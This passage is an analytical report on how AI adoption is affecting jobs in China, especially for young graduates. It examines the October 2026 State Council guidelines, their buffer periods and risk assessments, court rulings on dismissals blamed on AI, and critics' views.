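Short dramas are series of brief vertical episodes for mobile phones. The number of live-action series fell by about 75% in the first quarter of 2026 from a year earlier, according to Chinese media reports that PBS cited. Producers increasingly use AI to generate the pictures as well as to write scripts, which removes work for actors, camera operators and make-up artists. But the figure counts series rather than jobs, and it does not show how many crew members moved to AI productions, how many of them were young, or how much of the fall came from changes in demand.

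These cases are weak evidence about youth unemployment in particular, partly because Fei is 40 and Wang is 32. Reporters can interview someone who has lost a job, but a graduate whom a company never hired usually doesn't know that AI was the reason. Press coverage therefore tends to miss the group that the studies suggest is most affected.

PBS reported that large Chinese technology companies have cut or restructured tens of thousands of jobs, partly because of AI. Software employment as a whole was still rising in 2026, according to the NBS, so losses at individual companies can coexist with growth across the industry.

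### The claim that 70 million workers are at risk

In July 2026 *China at risk of increased youth joblessness as labour distress spreads* attributed to Citigroup a prediction that AI could eventually threaten to displace 70 million workers in China. The number probably comes from a percentage in the bank's own research. Citi's *AI Transition* (2026), published in April, recalls an earlier estimate that AI could affect about 31% of Chinese jobs and put around 9.6% at risk of displacement. China has roughly 734 million workers, according to Chen and colleagues, so:

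0.096 × 734 million = 70 million

Citi's estimate of 70 million covers workers of all ages and has no date attached. It is more than twice the urban youth labour force in spring 2023, so it cannot be a forecast of youth unemployment. Citi described the effects on the labour market as "largely potential rather than realized".

Exposure leads to job losses only if AI does the task reliably and cheaply enough for a firm to adopt it, and the firm then decides to employ fewer people instead of producing more. Citi's survey of 1,800 people in China suggests that many employers had not yet adopted AI. Nearly 70% of respondents used chatbots or agents every day, but mostly for personal purposes, and formal use at work was still limited. Younger respondents were the most worried about their jobs, even though they used AI less.

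The same caution applies to other large figures. ShanghaiTech classed 26.6% of online job advertisements in early 2026, about 10.6 million, as highly exposed to AI and with little need for human judgement. Employers were still trying to fill those jobs. *Large language models at work in China's labor market* (Chen, Ge and colleagues, 2025) also measured potential effects on occupations rather than jobs lost.

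### How economists and officials see it

Zhaopeng Xing of ANZ blames both weak domestic demand and AI. This fits the evidence better than blaming either alone, provided that AI gets the smaller share of the blame. Hiring was already weak before firms adopted AI widely, and the occupations most exposed to AI have since done worse than others.

Zhang Jie of Renmin University expects a larger shock. Interviewed about the guidelines in Beijing Daily's *防范对劳动力市场产生短期巨大冲击* (2026), he argued that the internet's main strength was connecting people, whereas AI's is replacing them. He said workers can change industries and learn new skills if the change is gradual, but a rapid change could hit the labour market hard. He still saw no need to exaggerate the anxiety, because the government can steer the pace of adoption and services such as tourism are creating jobs. His confidence depends on whether the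 new jobs suit the people who lose the old ones. A finance graduate, for example, may not want to work in a hotel.

When the human resources ministry announced plans in January 2026 for what became the guidelines, it acknowledged that AI was affecting jobs. Zuo noted in *With AI in the driving seat* that it was unclear how many jobs AI had eliminated. The NBS continued to attribute the summer rise in youth unemployment to the arrival of new graduates, an explanation that does not depend on AI. Chen Qin calls the pressure on entry-level jobs a "structural fact" but does not expect a systemic unemployment crisis in the long run.

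Views of the longer term differ more sharply. Eswar Prasad, an economist at Cornell University, told the Associated Press that AI would probably raise productivity but could severely disrupt employment and threaten social stability. Xuenan Cao of San Francisco Bay University said that China's population is ageing and shrinking, so automation could make up for some of the missing workers. That may be true by 2050, but the growing number of graduates over the next decade will need first jobs well before workers become scarce.

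## How the guidelines respond to these conditions

The October 2026 guidelines mainly help workers whose jobs AI may take over and people who can train for AI-related work. They offer less to graduates who can't find a first job, although AI seems to affect the hiring of beginners most. They also let firms decide how much protection to provide.

### From AI Plus to the guidelines

In 2024, before China's current AI policy, the central authorities called for assessments of job creation and unemployment risk alongside major policies and projects, according to the Beijing News (新京报) in *国务院部署应对AI替岗，劳动者转型能获得什么政策支持？* (2026). The State Council extended this to AI in August 2025. Its AI Plus policy included a directive to strengthen risk assessments for AI applications, steer innovation towards fields that could create more jobs, and reduce the impact on employment, the US legal site Lawfare reported.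 The October guidelines repeat much of this directive but specify more precisely when officials should carry out an assessment.

In January 2026, the human resources ministry promised a document on AI and jobs, along with support for key industries and for groups such as graduates, according to *China to Unveil Policy to Address AI's Impact on Jobs* (People's Government of Hunan Province, 2026). At the national legislature's session in March, officials emphasised job creation. The human resources minister, Wang Xiaoping, spoke of using AI to expand opportunities for the year's 12.7 million graduates, according to *China pins hopes on society-wide AI push to add jobs* (Gulf Times).

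The June employment plan focused more on job losses. It required the state to monitor how AI creates and destroys jobs, according to The Next Web's *China's new five-year plan makes tracking AI's hit to jobs a national priority*. It also set a target of 10 million subsidised training places a year and included programmes to create AI jobs and help workers change occupation. Zhang Ying lists these measures in the legal commentary *人工智能就业风险审查* (2026).

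Some delegates to the annual political meetings of March 2025 had suggested much tougher measures. Liu Qingfeng, the head of iFlytek, proposed special unemployment insurance for AI and a grace period of six to twelve months before layoffs. Lü Guoquan of the national trade union federation pointed to foreign practices such as a 30% limit on the share of workers a firm can replace in any one position, and extra taxes to fund unemployment benefits. Stephen G. describes both sets of proposals in *China on AI Job Loss*. The guidelines contain only a voluntary version of the grace period, and no special insurance, limit on replacement or tax.

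### Measures for each condition

| Condition | Main measures in the guidelines |
|---|---|
| AI adoption and displacement | AI first in dangerous or understaffed jobs, a careful pace in labour-intensive industries, advance notice, a buffer period, risk assessments |
| Large graduating classes | AI courses, training, placements in companies, support for start-ups |
| Slow growth and weak hiring | Loans for eligible firms that keep or add staff, expansion of services |
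| A growing AI industry | Core AI firms in the east, data labelling and device manufacturing in central and western regions, new AI occupations |
| Missing data on AI and jobs | A special survey, data sharing between departments, research centres |

The guidelines do not define "labour-intensive". The term usually refers to industries such as clothing and electronics assembly, so the careful pace would mostly protect factory workers. Clerical work, customer service and translation are more exposed to language models, but the guidelines do not single them out for a slower pace.

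Two of the instructions on displacement can also conflict. One calls for caution in labour-intensive industries, which include clothing. But the head of a robotics company told the Beijing News that clothing firms constantly need to replace workers who retire or leave. That would make the same factories a priority for automation under the other instruction. Local officials will have to decide which one applies.

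To help graduates, the State Council wants universities to add AI degrees quickly and to offer more AI "micro-majors", short sets of courses that students take alongside their main subject. New degrees will take years to help graduates, but short training courses can reach those already looking for work. Shanghai's certificate course for "AI promoters", which began before the guidelines, takes 40 class hours.

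More training makes sense because about 70% of unemployed young people are university graduates, according to Nie Riming of the Shanghai Institute of Finance and Law, whom Huang interviewed about the June plan. But a course leads to a job only if an employer has a vacancy. To address this, Shenzhen supports a company that leads a local training network only if the network can provide at least 300 jobs.

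Start-ups are to receive advice, incubation and money from existing government investment funds. This could help graduates with a marketable idea, but it may not create many jobs for others, since some of the new AI businesses are "one-person companies" that use agents to run online shops.

To encourage hiring, the State Council wants banks to include eligible AI companies and specialised small manufacturers in an existing loan scheme for firms that keep or add staff. Cheaper credit can help a firm that has orders but lacks the cash to hire, but the more common problem in 2026 was weak demand, and credit does little for a firm with too few customers. Nie called the June plan comprehensive but said that employment was "ultimately a growth issue". The same criticism applies to the guidelines, which include no direct measures to raise household spending or private investment in general.

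Some of the measures would improve jobs that young people already have. Under the guidelines, more platform workers would join the employees' pension scheme, and pilot schemes that insure them against injury at work would expand. One pilot started in Jilin province in July 2026 and covers 25 platform companies in passenger transport, delivery and local freight. A graduate who delivers food while looking for an office job could benefit from wider coverage.

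The special survey is to track the spread of AI, the jobs it creates and replaces, and changes in the skills employers need. This could fill the main gap in the adoption figures, which count the firms that use AI but don't measure how much work it does. Jiangsu, which announced a similar survey in September, also plans to use industrial electricity consumption and wage payments as early signs of trouble. The guidelines do not list the hiring of people without experience among the survey's topics, and they do not commit the State Council to publishing the results. Without figures on such hiring, the survey could miss much of AI's effect on young people.

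### Advance notice and the buffer period

The guidelines encourage firms that introduce AI on a large scale to try out an "unemployment buffer period" (失业缓冲期), with advance notice for affected workers and help moving to other work. The term had not appeared in a national policy document before, according to Economic Daily's *AI时代如何平衡创新和就业* (2026). The guidelines set no minimum length and no rate of pay for the period.

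The Labour Contract Law already requires employers to give 30 days' written notice or an extra month's pay when they dismiss workers in certain listed circumstances. A one-month buffer without training would therefore add very little.

The Beijing News describes two workers whose experience shows what a buffer might achieve. Ms Guo, who had studied Japanese, translated and checked subtitles for a company that sold short dramas abroad. The company first used AI for the translation and had her correct it, then gave both tasks to AI and cut her job. She negotiated a month to look for other work while still employed. Yuchen, who had worked in customer service at the online retailer JD.com for almost ten years, became an AI trainer there. He already knew which answers would confuse customers, so he could correct the chatbot's mistakes. JD.com had a suitable job for him, but many smaller firms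 would not have one.

Even JD.com cannot retrain everyone for a similar job. In June 2026, it announced a plan to send 700,000 frontline workers to vocational colleges to learn to repair and maintain robots. Zhang Ying notes that robot maintenance is expected to provide only about 10,000 jobs, or one for every 70 workers in the plan.

A voluntary buffer also costs money that a firm can easily avoid spending. Suppose a call centre employs 100 people at 8,000 yuan a month each and AI can do the work of 60. Keeping those 60 for a six-month buffer costs:

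60 × 8,000 × 6 = 2.88 million yuan

If 5% of the staff leave each month anyway, the firm can instead stop hiring and introduce AI gradually. It will be down to 40 people after about 18 months without dismissing anyone. No existing employee needs the buffer period, and it does not help the people who would have applied for the unfilled jobs. A longer or compulsory buffer could make hiring freezes more attractive.

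### How a risk assessment would work

If an AI project "in the field of market access" (市场准入领域) could cause a relatively large shock to jobs, the officials reviewing it are to assess the risk to employment at the same time. Market access means the rules on who may enter an industry, so the clause probably covers projects that already need official permission, such as driverless taxi services. For AI projects in other fields, officials are to assess the risk "in light of actual conditions", which leaves the choice to them.

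Zhang and Fan (2026), in *China Issues 18-Point Plan to Protect Workers From AI Job Losses*, describe the aim as shifting policy from reacting to layoffs to preventing displacement. But the assessment is not a general approval procedure for AI. A company that buys software to process invoices does not normally need a permit, and its decision would probably not be reviewed even if several accounting assistants lost their jobs as a result. In this way, too, the guidelines protect office workers less than they might appear to.

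The guidelines do not list the industries concerned, define a relatively large shock or set out a method. They also do not give officials explicit power to reject a project because of its effect on jobs. The only consequence they mention is that the departments concerned must arrange help for workers who need to change jobs.

Tiantai, a county in Zhejiang province, had already tried a wider employment assessment that could serve as a model. The developer of a major project submits its own assessment. The county's human resources department then examines the number of jobs and their stability, pay and social protection, and can ask outside experts for a further review. By the end of November 2025 the county had assessed 13 projects, according to the Beijing News.

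For one project, officials found that the developer would need AI data specialists from outside the county, so they began to plan local training. They postponed another, a platform for managing electricity supplies, partly because it would support too few local jobs. These examples show that an assessment can influence a project, but they concern jobs that a project would bring to the county. Jobs that AI would remove from existing firms, perhaps in another city, are harder to count.

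Shen Wei, an associate professor at Central China Normal University, proposes a fuller procedure in *减缓AI替代冲击 释放就业发展新动能* (2026). Before introducing AI, a firm would identify the jobs affected, the skills of the workers in those jobs and how hard it would be to place the workers elsewhere. During the change it would monitor staffing and adjust training. Afterwards it would check whether the workers who moved had succeeded in their new jobs.

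A hypothetical example shows why the last two steps are useful. A driverless taxi project would remove 600 drivers' jobs and create 150 in remote monitoring and maintenance, a net loss of 450. If only 60 of the drivers had the skills for the new jobs, 540 would need to find other work. An assessment that reported only the net loss would undercount the people who need help by 90. It would also miss the delay if the taxis arrived a year before the monitoring centre opened.

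### Duties, money and deadlines

The firmest instructions in the guidelines are for officials, who must assess the relevant market-access projects, pay unemployment benefits on time and in full, and act against unlawful uses of algorithms, such as discrimination in hiring. Officials already had most of these duties. Firms must continue to respect workers' existing rights to pay, rest and safe conditions, but they can choose whether to provide the buffer period, advance notice beyond what the law requires, and help with changing jobs.

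Zhang Ying concludes that the guidelines create no new compulsory duties for companies and no penalties. She expects the human resources ministry, the economic planners and local governments to issue more detailed rules within one or two years. She advises firms to start recording how their AI projects affect jobs and what retraining the firms offer. If she is right, the assessments could eventually constrain some projects.

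The State Council set no deadline for any of the 18 tasks and no budget. China has paid for a large programme of this kind before. According to Stephen G., the central government committed 100 billion yuan from 2016 to 2020 to support an estimated 1.3 million displaced coal workers, or about 77,000 yuan each, and expected local governments to contribute similar sums. Many local governments are now deep in debt, and some have struggled to pay their own staff. They would find it hard to finance a similar programme for workers displaced by AI, particularly because the jobs exposed to AI are spread across the country, while coal mines were concentrated in a few places.

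Unemployment benefits will not reach most people looking for a first job. To qualify, a person must have paid contributions for at least a year, lost a job involuntarily and registered as unemployed. A translator who loses a job to AI after three years can meet these conditions, but a graduate who has never been employed cannot.

### Dismissals blamed on AI

Chinese courts and arbitrators had begun to restrict AI-related dismissals before the guidelines appeared. The main legal question is whether introducing AI counts as a "major change in objective circumstances". Article 40 of the Labour Contract Law allows dismissal after such a change if the contract can no longer be carried out and the employer and employee cannot agree on a new one.

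A technology company in Beijing used AI to automate its map data collection, closed the department and dismissed a data collector. In December 2025 arbitrators ruled the dismissal unlawful. They reasoned that a major change must be unforeseeable and beyond the employer's control, like a natural disaster or a change in policy, whereas the company had chosen to adopt AI. They ordered the company to pay 791,815 yuan.

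In the Hangzhou case, Zhou supervised quality checks on AI models at a financial technology company for 25,000 yuan a month. The company tried to move Zhou to an ordinary operations job at 15,000 yuan, then ended the contract when the two sides could not agree. It did not explain until arbitration that AI could now do the checking. Zhou won at arbitration and in two courts, and received more than 260,000 yuan, about ten months' pay.

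A company in Guangzhou dismissed Wei, a graphic designer, after introducing AI image generation. The appeal court noted that the company still employed designers of another kind, so its need for design staff had not disappeared. The company had also offered Wei no training in working with AI and had negotiated only about severance pay.

The rulings are narrower than the general ban suggested by headlines such as Swezey's (2026) *Chinese court rules firms can't lay off workers on AI grounds*. According to Zhang Ying, who summarises all three cases, an employer has to show that the job has permanently disappeared, that it tried retraining and transfers, and that its offer was reasonable. A company that can prove all this may still be able to dismiss someone. The Beijing decision does not bind arbitrators elsewhere, although a lawyer told Stephen G. that it could influence them.

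The rulings have a loophole because judges examine the reason an employer gives for a dismissal. A company that cites poor performance or a reorganisation may avoid the question of AI, so companies that openly blame AI are more likely to lose in court than those that hide its role. Zhang Ying gives the example of a team of ten that needs only three people once they use AI. Seven people lose their jobs even though the role still exists, and each dismissal could look lawful.

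Winning a case also does not guarantee that a worker will find a comparable job. Zhou had not found one more than a year later. The worker in the Hangzhou case was 35, which many technology companies consider too old, according to Michigan Public's *China's courts side with workers displaced by AI, but job anxiety persists* (2026).

### Criticism and the official case for the policy

In March 2026 Shujing He, an analyst at Plenum, said that promoting AI appeared to be "a higher policy priority than pre-emptively addressing potential job displacement". The guidelines partly address this by telling officials to consider jobs before approving some projects. But their first task is still to carry out AI Plus, which has adoption targets for 2027 and 2030, and they do not make those targets depend on employment. Officials must increase AI use and limit its effect on jobs, but they have numerical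 targets only for AI use.

Critics of Chinese labour law also argue that employers risk little. After the Beijing decision, users of the question-and-answer site Zhihu pointed out that many workers avoid arbitration because it is tedious and could put off future employers. They slightly overstated the case in claiming that a company at worst pays the severance it owed anyway, because the Labour Contract Law sets compensation for unlawful dismissal at twice normal severance. Even so, a company can save money by breaking the law if fewer than half of the workers it dismisses bring a successful claim and it pays the others nothing.

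Eli Friedman, a labour scholar at Cornell University, told Michigan Public that the Chinese state had neither the capacity nor the interest to enforce its own laws rigorously. The legal article *论人工智能时代的促进友好型就业立法* argues that the law needs to give stronger protection to workers who lose their jobs when firms introduce AI.

Officials have not answered these criticisms point by point. Two weeks before the guidelines came out, Li Zhong, the vice-minister for human resources, promised stronger labour inspections and better assessment of how major policies and projects affect employment (Cover News 封面新闻, *人社部：实施适应人工智能发展促就业行动，推动就业向新向优*, 2026). State media have mostly defended the balance between adoption and protection. China Youth Daily wrote that the aim was to let workers respond earlier without slowing the technology (*"短暂的安静期"，政策应对最好的窗口期*, 2026). A Renmin University professor argued in China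 Education News that uncontrolled displacement would cause unbearable unemployment and create resistance to AI, which implies that protecting workers helps adoption to continue (*有效减缓人工智能应用就业替代影响*, 2026).

This is a reasonable argument for having a policy, but not for making the protection voluntary. Wei Qijia, a researcher at an institute under the state planning commission, went further than the guidelines and proposed that the government restrain the replacement of workers when it is unnecessary and brings no social benefit, according to Yicai's *国办发文定调！缓解AI就业替代，解法有哪些* (2026).

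Informal pressure may influence large companies more than the text of the guidelines does. According to Bloomberg's *AI Sparks Alarm in China With Call to Protect Worker Rights* (2026), the government had begun to warn employers, especially technology companies, against cutting jobs as they adopted AI. Firms that depend on official goodwill have good reason to heed these warnings. Officials can also spot a mass layoff much more easily than vacancies that a firm never advertised.

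The economist Cai Fang calls the present a "brief quiet period" in which the government can prepare before AI has a larger effect on jobs. He wants social protection to cover everyone, because it is getting harder to tell whether a person is out of work for individual reasons or because of a wider shock. The guidelines, however, offer help with changing jobs only to eligible workers "affected by AI displacement". Graduates whose applications go unanswered have almost no way to prove that AI is the cause, though a dismissed employee may be able to, as Zhou did.
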